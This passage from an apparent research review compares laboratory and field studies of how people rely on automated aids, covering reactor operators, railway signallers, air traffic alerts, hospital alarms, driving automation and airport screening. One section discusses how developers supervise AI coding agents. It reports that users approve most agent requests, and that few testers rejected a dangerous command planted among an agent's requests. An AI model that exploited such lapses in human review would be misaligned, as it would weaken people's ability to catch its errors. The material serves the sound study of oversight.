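The students checked whether a control was in the right position, opened or closed valves, and watched gauges for changes. Eighteen former operators of power plants or naval reactors then did the same kinds of task on panels restored to their full complexity.

Both groups found watching the gauges the hardest. On a common workload scale from 0 to 100, the students' averages ranged from about 30 to 40. The former operators averaged 37.5 for watching gauges, 23.7 for checking and 25.0 for operating valves. Hughes and colleagues regard the shared ranking of tasks as more important than the exact scores. The scores were unstable. Former operators in one of the two control-room roles averaged 19.6 and those in the other averaged 37.9, although the roles involved much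 the same work. Each role had only nine people.

Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2022), in *Novices as Models of Expert Operators*, compared 71 of the students with the same 18 experts and with 30 other experts who had used a full-scale simulator with physical switches and dials. Overall workload did not differ significantly between students and experts on the touchscreen simulator, but it did between the two groups of experts. Only one of the 18 on the touchscreens reported high workload, compared with 12 of the 30 at the physical panels. The equipment and procedure therefore seem to have affected workload at least as much as expertise did.

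Lin and colleagues concluded that trained novices can serve as models of expert operators, but their comparison doesn't support so strong a conclusion. With 71 students and 18 experts, the study was likely to detect a difference between the groups only if it was about three-quarters of a standard deviation or larger. The researchers had also simplified the students' task so that it would be about as demanding for them as the full task is for an expert. Similar workload ratings suggest that they simplified it well, but don't show that students and experts work in the same way.

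A scoring system designed around students might count some of the experts' habits as slowness or forgetfulness. When a gauge crossed the level they had to report, some waited 30 to 45 seconds to make sure the reading was stable. Others asked the supervisor to repeat an instruction after they had found the control, apparently as a further check. The experts did do badly at registering small gauge changes. They caught only 48 per cent in one role and 33 per cent in the other, so experience did not make prolonged watching easy.

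Expertise also depended on the plant. The best performers were student assistants who had worked through the scenario about 30 times while helping to run the experiment. The only former operator from the plant on which the simulator was modelled did as well as they did. Operators who had worked with other types of reactor had the most trouble, and sometimes misread colours or the direction of switches because their old plants used different conventions. Experimenters who recruit experts without asking where they worked may therefore get people whose habits are wrong for the task.

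These results suggest that experiments with novices should use tasks whose steps people can learn in a short training course, and that researchers should check that participants have learned them. Hughes and colleagues limited their claims to tasks of this kind and excluded those that require an operator to reason about the plant. Researchers should also ask only which task or display is more demanding, because the ranking of conditions held up better than the scores. Lin and colleagues add that students may be reasonable stand-ins for future operators of digital control rooms, for which no experienced operators yet exist. But those operators will have far more training when they start work.

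These results don't show that students can replace operators in experiments on reliance, because the comparison was about workload and the participants had no automated aid to accept or overrule. Trained students can catch an aid's mistake when doing so requires only a routine check, such as reading a tank level. But catching other mistakes requires noticing that a diagnosis makes no physical sense, and the NRC researchers deliberately left out that sort of reasoning.

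Learners do not always become steadily more like experts. Lau and Boring (2022), in *Toward a Consequential Validity Perspective for Selecting Participant Groups*, describe medical students practising keyhole surgery. As the students improved, they finished faster, but their eye movements looked less expert for a while before becoming more so. A test that compared only beginners with surgeons would miss this middle stage and might lead a hospital to drop promising trainees.

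Lau and Boring conclude that the right participants for an experiment depend on the decision it is meant to inform. Experiments with students on a simplified process might support using a new kind of display in a plant that has not yet been built, where the owner can train staff to use it. The same experiments are much weaker evidence for replacing the displays in an operating plant, whose staff have years of habits to unlearn.

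### What full-scope simulators still lack

A full-scope simulator can reproduce a plant's physics and still make operators' behaviour hard to measure. In *Comparing Operator Workload and Performance Between Digitized and Analog Simulated Environments*, Hughes, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2023) compared 18 touchscreen users with 30 users of physical panels. The more realistic simulator made it difficult to record what operators did with the controls, so the researchers had to judge performance from video of the operators' communication.

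The comparison also shows that the ranking of tasks can differ between simulators. Operators communicated least accurately while watching gauges on the touchscreens, but while checking controls at the physical panels, although the broad trends in workload were similar. The two groups followed different procedures, one with 12 steps and the other with 69, so the simulator may not have caused the difference in ranking.

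Realistic scenarios are hard to control because a skilled crew can reach a good outcome in many ways. The NRC researchers therefore had a member of their own team play the senior operator and direct the others. This made participants' experiences more similar but removed some of the freedom that makes a crew's response interesting. In an ordinary control room, the senior operator might be the one who notices that the aid is wrong.

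The degree of automation is also hard to define in realistic simulators. Jamieson and Skraaning revisited a 1998 experiment in which experts had classified six realistic scenarios as involving high or low automation. They tried to confirm the classifications using logs of what the automatic systems and the operators had done. Almost any classification was possible, depending on how they did the calculation. In real work, changing how much the machine does usually changes the job as well, so it may be impossible to vary the automation alone.

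Access is also a problem, because utilities and training centres need their simulators for training, and licensed operators are few and busy. Hughes and colleagues ruled out facilities of both kinds for their research, partly because the samples would have been small and the experimental control limited. Because of these constraints, the most realistic experiments are often the least able to detect an effect, and their null results are easy to over-interpret.

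Simulator sessions are also short, observed and free of real danger. Crews do not usually go to a simulator to watch a plant run normally, so they have good reason to expect that something will go wrong. The sessions leave out their employer's staffing decisions, maintenance backlog and attitude to delays. Skraaning and Jamieson, who favour studying such influences, found them difficult to build into an experiment even with a high-fidelity simulator.

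Licensed operators may also be new to the aid. Those in the 2009 Halden study had never worked with automation that took active control of a whole plant. They knew how a reactor behaves but had no history of trusting this system, getting used to it or learning where it fails. Recruiting more experienced operators would not solve this, because operators gain that history only by using the aid at work.

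## Do workplaces show the same patterns as the laboratory?

Some British railway signallers have worked with an automated aid for years, unlike participants in simulator studies. Automated Route Setting (ARS) has run on parts of the network for decades. It sets each train's route from the timetable, decides which train goes first when some are late, and can handle every timetabled service in normal conditions. The signallers watch it and step in when they expect it to choose badly. Anticipating a bad choice takes experience, because ARS does not show which route it will set next.

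Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed 21 of these signallers at eight workstations in four control centres. All had used ARS for at least five years. A researcher recorded each man's activity every five seconds for 90 minutes, then asked him to rate 19 statements about the system. Some signallers were observed twice, making 24 sessions in total.

| Activity | Average share of time | Lowest | Highest |
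|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the screens | 48% | 16% | 73% |
| Not signalling | 22% | 4% | 66% |
| Planning | 11% | 3% | 23% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1% | 19% |
| Communicating | 8% | 0.4% | 21% |

### Working around the automation

A signaller chose to work without ARS in only one of the 24 sessions. In the others, signallers left it on and worked around it, by blocking it from one stretch of track or setting a route before it could. The operators of Lee and Moray's simulated juice plant also seldom switched modes, so this part of the laboratory pattern carried over. But a researcher who recorded only whether ARS was on would have missed the difference between a signaller who spent 19 per cent of his time intervening and one who spent 1 per cent.

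Being able to use ARS for only part of the work may also explain why the signallers kept using it despite their doubts about it. On average, they neither agreed nor disagreed that they trusted it. They agreed that it worked well on a normal day but strongly disagreed that it did so during disruption, and most thought it less competent than themselves. In the laboratory, people tend to take over when they have more confidence in themselves than in the automation. But the signallers could leave the easy trains to ARS and take over only the difficult ones.

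To test whether trust was related to behaviour, Balfe and colleagues compared the men who had intervened most at each workstation with those who had intervened least. Those who intervened least trusted ARS more, as expected from laboratory studies. The reported test implies a gap in trust of about 1.4 standard deviations, whereas Patton's average laboratory correlation of .15 corresponds to about 0.3. The larger gap is poor evidence that trust matters more at work. With eight men in one group and five in the other, the true gap could be close to zero or above two standard deviations, and leaving out the men in the middle exaggerates the observed gap.

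Balfe and colleagues put more weight on which statements the two groups answered differently. The men who intervened least were more likely to say they understood how ARS works and why it makes its decisions. Of six statements about reliability and competence, the groups differed on only one. The researchers suggest that trust in real automation may differ fundamentally from trust in laboratory automation, where reliability has consistently mattered most.

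That goes further than the results allow. Laboratory researchers vary an aid's reliability, but these signallers all worked with the same highly reliable system, so reliability could hardly explain the differences between them, though it could still matter if ARS started to fail. The finding is better evidence of why operators differ once an aid is good enough for nearly everyone to keep using it. Cause could also run the other way, since a signaller who leaves ARS alone sees more of what it does and may come to understand it better.

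The statistics are also fragile. Nineteen statements and three kinds of activity make 57 tests. Nine looked significant, compared with about three expected by chance, but none of the nine remained significant after a standard correction for running so many tests.

The signallers' trust had no detectable relation to how much they watched the screens, although laboratory participants who trust automation more tend to look at it less. With only 14 men, the comparison had perhaps a one-in-five chance of detecting an effect of the usual laboratory size. Balfe and colleagues also classed watching as active or passive by whether a man was sitting up or leaning back, but an observer cannot tell what somebody takes in. Students in the space-capsule experiment opened the right readings and still did not absorb them.

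Some of the variation did not come from stable attitudes. One signaller worked at the same workstation on two days when it was reportedly running smoothly, but intervened far more on one day than on the other. His general trust in ARS is unlikely to have changed that much.

A qualitative study by Lyons and others (2016), described by Balfe and colleagues, points to a similar mixture of influences on test pilots' trust in a prototype collision-avoidance system for an air force. The pilots' trust depended on the system's performance and false-alarm rate, as laboratory work would suggest, but also on its transparency and on how familiar they were with the flight manoeuvre. The study did not examine whether trust affected how the pilots used the system.

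### False alarms in air traffic control

In the laboratory, false alarms change behaviour as well as trust. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and sounded alarms while they did it. Depending on the condition, 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the alarms were true. About 90 per cent of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, and the rest responded to all the alarms or none. Researchers use the term "cry-wolf effect" for the tendency to ignore alarms after too many false ones.

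Responding to the same percentage of alarms as are true is a bad policy if the person cannot tell which ones are true. Suppose 25 alarms in 100 are true and someone responds to 25 picked at random. On average, they will respond to about 6 true alarms and 19 false ones, and miss the other 19 true alarms.

Air traffic controllers receive a conflict alert when software predicts that two aircraft will soon come too close. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) used radar tracks to study 497 of these alerts at five facilities. Wickens and colleagues judged 47 per cent of them false. Controllers who behaved like the students would therefore have ignored nearly half of the true alerts. But controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to miss true alerts or respond to them late, and aircraft there did not get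 too close more often. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the cry-wolf effect appeared to be absent.

Five facilities are too few to rule out a moderate effect. If each counts as one observation, the correlation between false alerts and missed responses would have to reach about .9 to be statistically significant.

A larger American study found behaviour that looks much more like a cry-wolf effect. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) examined 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude warnings. It combined software records with voice recordings from 22 facilities, some handling aircraft en route and others handling aircraft around airports.

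| | En route | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict alerts that got no response | 62% | 44% |
| Low-altitude warnings that got no response | 91% | 61% |
| Conflict alerts that were over almost at once | 31% | 36% |

The controllers probably had good reasons for not responding to 62 per cent of alerts, although the same behaviour in an experiment would be a clear case of the cry-wolf effect. When they did respond to a conflict, they had acted before the alert 67 per cent of the time, and many other alerts ended so quickly that the problem must have been solved already or gone away by itself. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81 to 87 per cent of conflict alerts gave controllers no useful information. A controller who looks at an alert and correctly decides to do nothing also leaves the same record as one who never looks.

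None of the unanswered alerts led to an operational error, such as aircraft coming closer than the rules allow. This is reassuring, but with at least 267 conflict alerts unanswered, the true error rate could still be about one in 90. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had asked for the study because controllers seemed to have responded badly to alerts in several incidents. Allendoerfer and colleagues still warned that so many useless alerts could desensitize people. Wickens had commented on their analysis, so the two studies are not fully independent.

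Later laboratory work may explain why controllers differ from Bliss's students. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with 256 people, in which 10 to 90 per cent of alarms were true. When participants could not check an alarm and half or fewer were true, most left many alarms unanswered. This effect was much weaker when they could check, even if checking took more effort. It also depended on how busy they were with other tasks.

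Controllers can check whether an alert is real because the radar display shows the aircraft that set it off. Most of them were already watching the display, as Thackray and Touchstone's students were. The effect Bliss found therefore did not occur in the same direction in air traffic control, while the effect in Manzey and colleagues' second experiment seems to have done so. This explanation was formed after the results were known, and controllers also differ from students in training and responsibility.

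The laboratory evidence might not have predicted much of an effect at these facilities anyway. Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment by Getty and others in which people still responded quickly when 39 per cent of alarms were true, and slowed down only when 25 per cent were. At the five facilities, 53 per cent of alarms were true.

In some workplaces, a larger share of alerts is false than in any of these experiments. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) reports that 313 of 315 conflict alerts in West African upper airspace over 11 months were false. That is about one alert a day, with fewer than one in a hundred true, whereas at least one in ten was true in every experiment above. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* concludes that designers are justified in accepting more false alarms because misses have serious consequences, but it tested four false alarms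 for every miss, so its advice may not hold at rates like those in West Africa.

### Alarms on a hospital ward

The figures for bedside monitors are close to the West African ones. Bonafide, Localio and Holmes (2017), in *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms*, filmed nurses' responses in a children's hospital. Fewer than 1 per cent of alarms required action, and nurses took more than ten minutes on average to respond.

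This fits the cry-wolf effect better than the air traffic results do, perhaps partly because a controller only has to glance at a display to check an alert, while a nurse may have to leave another patient and walk to the room. The extra effort of checking made no difference in Manzey and colleagues' experiments, but their participants gave up only a little time on a computer task.

The average delay alone does not show that false alarms slowed the nurses' responses. A nurse may be slow because she is busy with someone else, and a few very long delays can raise the average considerably. A researcher would have to compare the same nurse's responses after periods with few alarms and periods with many, at similar workloads. Even then, the effects of alarms and workload may be hard to separate, because the patients whose monitors sound most often may also be the ones who keep her busiest.

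Hospitals and control rooms also have alarms that are correct but require no action, which most experiments leave out. For example, a monitor may correctly signal that a child's heart rate has crossed a limit when the child needs no help. Allendoerfer and colleagues found conflict alerts that were valid by the software's rules but useless to the controller. Ignoring a true alarm is normally a mistake in an experiment but often isn't at work, so the share of true alarms that people ignore doesn't measure the same thing in both settings.

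### Getting used to automated driving

Drivers, unlike air traffic controllers, often start using automation with no training beyond the owner's manual. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) describes a study by Beggiato and others in which 15 people used adaptive cruise control for the first time. The system keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front, but its sensors have limits, so the driver sometimes has to take over. The participants read the manual, then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive, levelled off by the fifth and never fell much.

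In Rittenberg and colleagues' laboratory experiment, by contrast, trust fell even as the aid improved. The setting is only one possible reason for the difference. The laboratory participants started with a poor aid and got no direct feedback, whereas the drivers had read about the system's limits and could see whether the car kept its distance. A laboratory experiment with a good aid and immediate feedback might well produce the same rise in trust.

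The time it took, five drives spread over weeks, is harder to reproduce in a simulator, because a single visit would capture only the steep early part of the curve. In *How to Design Valid Simulator Studies for Investigating User Experience*, Hock, Kraus and colleagues warn that people in simulators mostly show their first reaction to an automated car rather than the behaviour that would develop with daily use.

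The drivers' trust stayed steady, but they forgot limits of the system that they had read about and never met on the road. A trust questionnaire would not have shown that they were forgetting when they might need to take over. Walker and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should measure experience by the range of situations a driver has met instead of the distance driven. By that measure, ten trips along one route may give a driver rather little experience.

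Hock and colleagues report that manual driving in simulators predicts manual driving on real roads to a considerable degree. Simulator studies of automated driving have added complications that could distort how much participants use the automation. Between 80 and 90 per cent of simulator participants report some sickness, and between 5 and 30 per cent feel too ill to finish. Automation can make this worse, presumably because people who aren't steering cannot anticipate how the car will move. Participants may therefore leave the automation off to avoid nausea, which researchers could easily mistake for distrust. Recruitment can have the opposite effect, since people who volunteer to try a self-driving car may refuse to switch it off.

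Hock and colleagues cite studies in which a simulator's sensation of motion and amount of traffic also affected how well people took over from the car. A simulator that does not move might still show which of two warnings drivers respond to better, but its reaction times could not safely be used to decide how many seconds of warning a driver needs. Nor could the trust ratings in Beggiato's study, because they do not measure how quickly people would take over.

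### Supervising AI coding agents

Software developers now provide field data on a larger scale than any railway or hospital study can. Many use coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands for them. A developer can approve each action, or let the agent work and interrupt it if something goes wrong.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervise Claude Code, the AI company's own agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with every action approved automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among those who had reached 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is the work an agent does in response to one message.)

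Schuler and Yang's students also checked their aid less as they used it, so the change went in the same direction in a 17-minute task as over months of work. The rise in interruptions seems to conflict with the growing complacency described in laboratory studies. Anthropic attributes the rise to experienced users no longer approving every action, but watching the agent and intervening when needed.

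That may be right, but longer turns could produce the same figures. If a user has a 0.5 per cent chance of interrupting at each action, the chance of an interruption is about 5 per cent in a turn of 10 actions and between 9 and 10 per cent in a turn of 20. The rate per turn nearly doubles even though the user is no more watchful.

The increase in automatic approval has a similar problem, because people who stay differ from people who leave. Imagine 100 new users, of whom 20 always use automatic approval and 80 never do. If 50 of the 80 give up the tool and everyone else stays, the rate of automatic approval rises from 20 to 40 per cent without anyone changing their behaviour. Anthropic also mentions that some users may have taken a while to change the default setting, which required them to approve each action.

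Independent data suggest that interruptions are only a small part of how developers supervise agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to share their logs. The developers interrupted the agent in 4.5 per cent of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users, but corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7 per cent. An experiment that gave people only a stop button would therefore leave out most of this supervision.

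Developers kept 65 per cent of the agent's code in sessions where the agent wrote virtually all the code they committed, and 56 per cent in sessions where they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher figure could reflect either better code or lighter scrutiny. Code from the sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code written by people. This makes lighter scrutiny more plausible, though the two kinds of session may also have involved different kinds of software.

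Expertise seems to affect reliance differently in agentic coding than in many experiments. In the laboratory, people who are confident of their own ability tend to use automation less. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, each message from an expert led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with 5 for a novice. An expert who can describe a job precisely gains more by delegating it, but that skill is no use to a participant who can only accept or reject an answer. The comparison may be partly circular, because an AI model judged each user's expertise from the transcript, partly by how precisely they gave directions, and precise directions may themselves let an agent do more before it has to stop.

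Large differences between individuals, like those among Schuler and Yang's students, recur in almost every setting. Signallers at the same workstation, with nearly identical traffic, differed widely in how much they watched and intervened. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, found that the freedom they gave their agents varied much more between developers than between activities. Designers can probably rely on this pattern more than on any laboratory average.

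In the same survey, 57 per cent of developers said that they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, but this does not establish whether they would notice a serious error. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission to act. This does not by itself show carelessness, because someone who checked every request would still approve nearly all of them if nearly all were harmless. Users do reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent proposes.

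To find out what people miss, Anthropic had a research firm pay 1,053 testers to work with the agent in a test environment, and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. In the space-capsule experiment, 35 of the 44 students who received a wrong diagnosis (80 per cent) rejected the first one. People in both studies accepted errors they could have caught, but the proportion who did so differed greatly between the two tasks.

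Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This resembles Molloy and Parasuraman's finding that people are less likely to catch a late failure than an early one. However, the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. Anthropic published the result to support replacing manual approval with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people review requests badly.

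The survey and the experiment may both be accurate, because they concern different kinds of error. Developers most often said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, chosen a poor approach or changed more than they asked. Such mistakes are easy to see in the finished work. A dangerous command is harder to notice because it appears in the same format as dozens of harmless ones, much like the wrong diagnosis in the space-capsule experiment.

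### Why field data are not an answer key

When a field study and an experiment disagree, the field result may be the mistaken one, because experimenters know which of an aid's outputs were wrong and field researchers often don't. Once an air traffic controller has turned an aircraft, nobody can observe whether it would have come too close to another. The share of alerts counted as false or useless therefore depends heavily on the researchers' definitions. Wickens and colleagues called 47 per cent of conflict alerts false, while Allendoerfer and colleagues considered more than 80 per cent useless.

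The same uncertainty affects the terms misuse and disuse. Balfe and colleagues describe the signallers' interventions as disuse of ARS, but that is correct only if ARS would have done at least as well when left alone, which their study could not establish. A signaller who stopped ARS from holding up an express behind a slow train was relying on it appropriately. For coding agents, Anthropic inferred success from transcripts and could not observe whether anyone later used the code.

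Rare failures are as hard to study at work as in the laboratory. The 24 observations of signallers total 36 hours. If ARS made one dangerous error in every 1,000 hours, the researchers would have had less than a 4 per cent chance of seeing one. They could describe how much the signallers watched, but not how often they would miss a failure, which is what complacency experiments measure. Accident records include more failures, but they leave out errors that somebody caught in time.

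People in field studies also choose to take part, and may behave differently because of it. The signallers had agreed to let a researcher sit nearby, and she recorded the time they spent chatting to her as time not signalling. Baumann and colleagues describe the developers who shared their logs as early adopters. These developers may be more enthusiastic about coding agents, or more skilled at correcting them, than most people who use them at work.

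Field researchers usually can't assign people to conditions. For example, no one gave some signallers a better understanding of automatic route setting (ARS) and then counted their interventions. Larger samples do not solve this problem. With 400,000 sessions, Anthropic could estimate the difference between experts and novices precisely, but it still had to adjust statistically because the two groups gave the agent different work.

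Finally, the system may change while researchers study it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 6,000 sessions from Baumann and colleagues' data, in which developers kept 44 per cent of the agents' code. In the larger release, they kept 59 per cent. The agents may have improved, the new participants may have had easier work, or developers may have become less demanding. Anthropic's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have trusted the agent more, but they also had fewer mistakes to correct.

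A change in a product's settings can have a larger effect than any change in its users. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans so that software reviews the agent's actions and users no longer approve each one. Manual approvals will presumably fall sharply then, even among people whose trust in the agent has not changed.

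## How can researchers get closer to real work without losing experimental control?

Researchers can use several methods that fall between field studies, where they have little control over what happens, and laboratory experiments, where they gain control by making the task artificial. Each method keeps some parts of the job and drops others, so the right choice depends on what the researcher wants to find out.

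### Microworlds

A microworld is a computer simulation of a simplified system that changes over time, partly by itself and partly in response to what the participant does. Lee and Moray's juice plant and the space capsule are both examples. In a microworld, someone who orders the wrong repair still has to deal with the fault and has less time to do it, whereas at Fort Sill a wrong answer on one slide had no effect on the next.

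Brehmer and Dörner (1993), in *Experiments with computer-simulated microworlds*, presented microworlds as a way to escape the limits of both laboratory and field research. According to Funke (2001), in *Dynamic systems as tools for analysing human judgement*, they argued that a microworld can be faithful to real tasks while the experimenter still controls what influences behaviour. Funke writes that microworlds differ from static problems in that their variables affect one another and the system keeps changing.

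His example has two controls, A and B, and two readings, Y and Z, which the computer updates in steps:

next Y = 2A

next Z = 3A − 2B + 0.5Y + 0.9Z

Suppose everything starts at zero and a participant sets A to 1 for a single step. Z rises to 3. At the next step A is back at zero, but Z rises further, to 3.7 (0.5 × 2 + 0.9 × 3), before it starts to fall. Participants see the readings but not the equations, so anyone who judged by the first reading would underestimate the effect of their action. The researcher knows the equations and can calculate the best response and how much each mistake worsens the result, which would be much harder in a real plant.

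Funke also points out that researchers have built very different microworlds, so their results are hard to compare, and a finding may come from the peculiarities of one simulated task. Even the labels on the variables can strongly affect what people do. He proposes building several tasks from the same kind of equations. A researcher could then check whether people miss as many failures when the system is called a sugar factory as when it is called a spacecraft.

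The psychologist Wayne Gray pointed out in 2002 that a simulation is meant to reproduce some aspects of a task and leave out others, such as danger and cost. Which aspects to keep depends on the explanation the researcher wants to test. Suppose the question is why ship's officers fail to notice that a navigation display has the wrong position. The microworld needs a second source of position information that takes time to consult, other work for the officers to do, and long stretches in which nothing is wrong. Without the second source, nobody could catch the error, and if consulting it took no time, almost everybody might. The researcher can leave out the view from the bridge unless officers would use it to check where they are. If the researcher is unsure whether a feature matters, it is safest to run the experiment with and without it.

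Lau and Boring compare microworlds with other ways to estimate how often reactor operators make errors. Studies of licensed operators in full-scope simulators can't include enough operators to measure rare errors. Researchers can also collect data from operators' training sessions, as the NRC does, but they may have too little control over the sessions to get complete data. Testing students on simplified simulators is cheap, but the results may not carry over to operators. One such simulator is Rancor, a game-like microworld of a nuclear power plant that Boring helped develop (Ulrich, Lew and colleagues, 2017). Lau and Boring say that researchers still lack a good way to match students' tasks to operators'. Nobody knows how large and complicated a microworld must be for a student to face the equivalent of a professional's power plant.

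### Sampling situations as well as people

Brunswik's representative design, applied to an automated aid, means letting failures occur in the circumstances that cause them. Suppose a ship's collision alarm works badly in heavy rain, when officers can see least and have most to do. If an experimenter spreads its failures at random over a session, most will come in clear weather, when an officer can catch them by looking out of the window. This could make officers look better at catching failures than they are at sea. But random failures also make an experienced officer's distrust of the alarm in rain useless, which could make officers look worse.

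The most direct approach is to draw cases from a workplace's records, along with the aid's actual output for each one. If failures are rare, researchers can include extra ones and correct for this afterwards. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) used this method to study the images that airports use to test security staff. The researchers drew 600 images from 14 X-ray machines, half in winter and half in summer because people pack differently. Staff had missed a quarter of the images in this sample, compared with only about a tenth overall, so the researchers adjusted their percentages to correct for the difference.

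In that study, people only rated how realistic the images looked. In an experiment on reliance, the adjustment would correct the mix of cases but not what participants had come to expect. Participants who meet a failure in every fourth case will watch for the next one, and adjusting the percentages later cannot undo that.

Realistic sampling also makes causes harder to separate. If the alarm fails only in rain, the researcher can't tell whether officers miss its failures because of poor visibility, the extra work or something about the failures themselves. A second experiment, in which rain and failures occur independently, could help explain the misses in the first.

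### Reweighting the results

Researchers who record results separately for each situation can recombine them to fit a particular job. In a hypothetical experiment, people accept an aid's wrong advice 10 per cent of the time when their workload is low and 40 per cent when it is high. Half of the wrong advice comes at each level of workload, so the overall figure is 25 per cent.

A hospital wants to know what to expect from its own staff, whose workload is low 90 per cent of the time. Weighting the two rates by working time gives 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 13 per cent. But the hospital's aid makes 80 per cent of its errors when workload is high, perhaps because staff then enter data hastily. People can accept wrong advice only when the aid gives some, so the right weights are the shares of the aid's failures:

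p(accept | wrong) = p(low load | wrong) × 0.10 + p(high load | wrong) × 0.40

| Weights taken from | Low load | High load | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experiment | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| The hospital's working time | 90% | 10% | 13% |
| The aid's failures at the hospital | 20% | 80% | 34% |

The true figure is more than two and a half times the estimate based on working time, although the staff and the aid are the same in both calculations. If the aid makes ten errors in 1,000 decisions, eight occur in the 100 decisions made under high load, so its error rate is 8 per cent under high load and about 0.2 per cent under low load.

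The calculation depends on several assumptions. The staff must accept wrong advice as often as the participants did at the same workload, even though they have more experience, see failures less often and have more at stake. "High load" must mean the same in the experiment as on the ward. The aid's errors under high load must be no harder to spot than those in the experiment. Knowing when the aid fails also requires records of the right answers. The assumption about behaviour matters a great deal, because varying the staff's acceptance rate under high load from 20 to 60 per cent would move the overall figure from 18 to 50 per cent.

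Weighting by workload adjusts for only one difference in setting, which *Elements of External Validity* (Egami and Hartman, 2023) calls context. It does not correct for an aid that behaves differently from the experimental one, or for outcomes the experiment did not measure, such as harm to patients.

Generalizing across contexts is especially difficult because workplaces usually differ in more ways than there are workplaces to study. For example, Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026), in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, use experiments in six countries to predict the effect of microcredit, small loans to poor households, in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Their analysis includes nine terms that describe a country's lending conditions, such as interest rates and loan sizes, but six countries provide at most five independent comparisons. Studying more households in each country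 would make that country's result more precise but would not add another comparison between countries.

One of their numerical examples can be adapted to automation. Suppose a warning label reduces the acceptance of wrong advice by 5 percentage points at a quiet hospital with old software, and by 17 points at a busy hospital with new software. The 12-point difference could come from the workload, the software or both, and a million more cases from the same two hospitals would not show which. Researchers therefore can't predict the label's effect at a busy hospital with old software without further assumptions. If they assume that the two influences add up and that neither is larger than 10 points, the workload must account for between 2 and 10 points of the difference. The label should then reduce acceptance at the busy hospital with old software by 7 to 15 points.

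Boyarsky and colleagues recommend adding such assumptions one at a time and reporting how each changes the range. A hospital manager who doubts the 10-point limit can then see how much the conclusion depends on it.

### Test cases in live work

If researchers can mix test cases, for which they know the right answer, into staff's normal work, they don't have to estimate how the situations in that job combine.

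Many airports already use threat image projection, which adds stored X-ray images of bombs, guns or knives to images of passengers' bags. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) reports that this is typically done to 1 to 4 per cent of bags. A screener who suspects a forbidden item presses a button, and the system immediately indicates whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener has to examine the bag again without the added image.

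Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. When the images were hard enough, about 100 tests per person were sufficient for 70 per cent of the variation in scores to reflect real differences between screeners. A screener at this airport would have to examine about 3,400 bags to complete 100 tests, because 2.9 per cent of bags contained a fictional item. Scores that affect someone's job should be more precise. Raising the 70 per cent to 90 would take about 390 tests, according to the standard formula that Buser and colleagues used.

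In nearly 1,200 covert trials, the scores also predicted which screeners would catch real forbidden items that testers carried through the checkpoint. An earlier study of the same question found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another.

Because the tests run all day, they can show patterns that a laboratory session might miss or exaggerate. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study of live checkpoints in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when workload was high. The fall was 2 per cent at first but accelerated during the shift.

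The tests also change the job they measure. Most screeners will never see a real bomb, but fictional ones appear every few dozen bags and come with immediate feedback. Airports use the system partly because they expect the frequent exposure and the feedback to improve detection. Screeners know that the system monitors them, and some airports reward or penalize them for their scores. The scores therefore measure performance with the tests in place, and screeners might do worse without them. The version that Buser and colleagues studied also records only hits and misses, so someone who pressed the button for every bag would get a perfect score.

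Some test images are easy to recognize as tests. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 51 screeners rated 600 images, and 34 per cent of the images showed either a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65 per cent for loose items in trays and 8 per cent for bags. The software places weapons at random rather than where a smuggler would hide them. Screeners who learn to spot these oddities could improve their scores without getting better at finding weapons.

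Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, prepared 100 test mammograms by hand, 50 with cancer and 50 without, and slipped them into the routine screening work of an American hospital over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3 to 1 per cent, an increase they considered too small to affect behaviour. Fourteen radiologists each read about eight of these cases. Nine months after this phase ended, six of them read all 100 in a laboratory session of about three hours.

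| | In routine work | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
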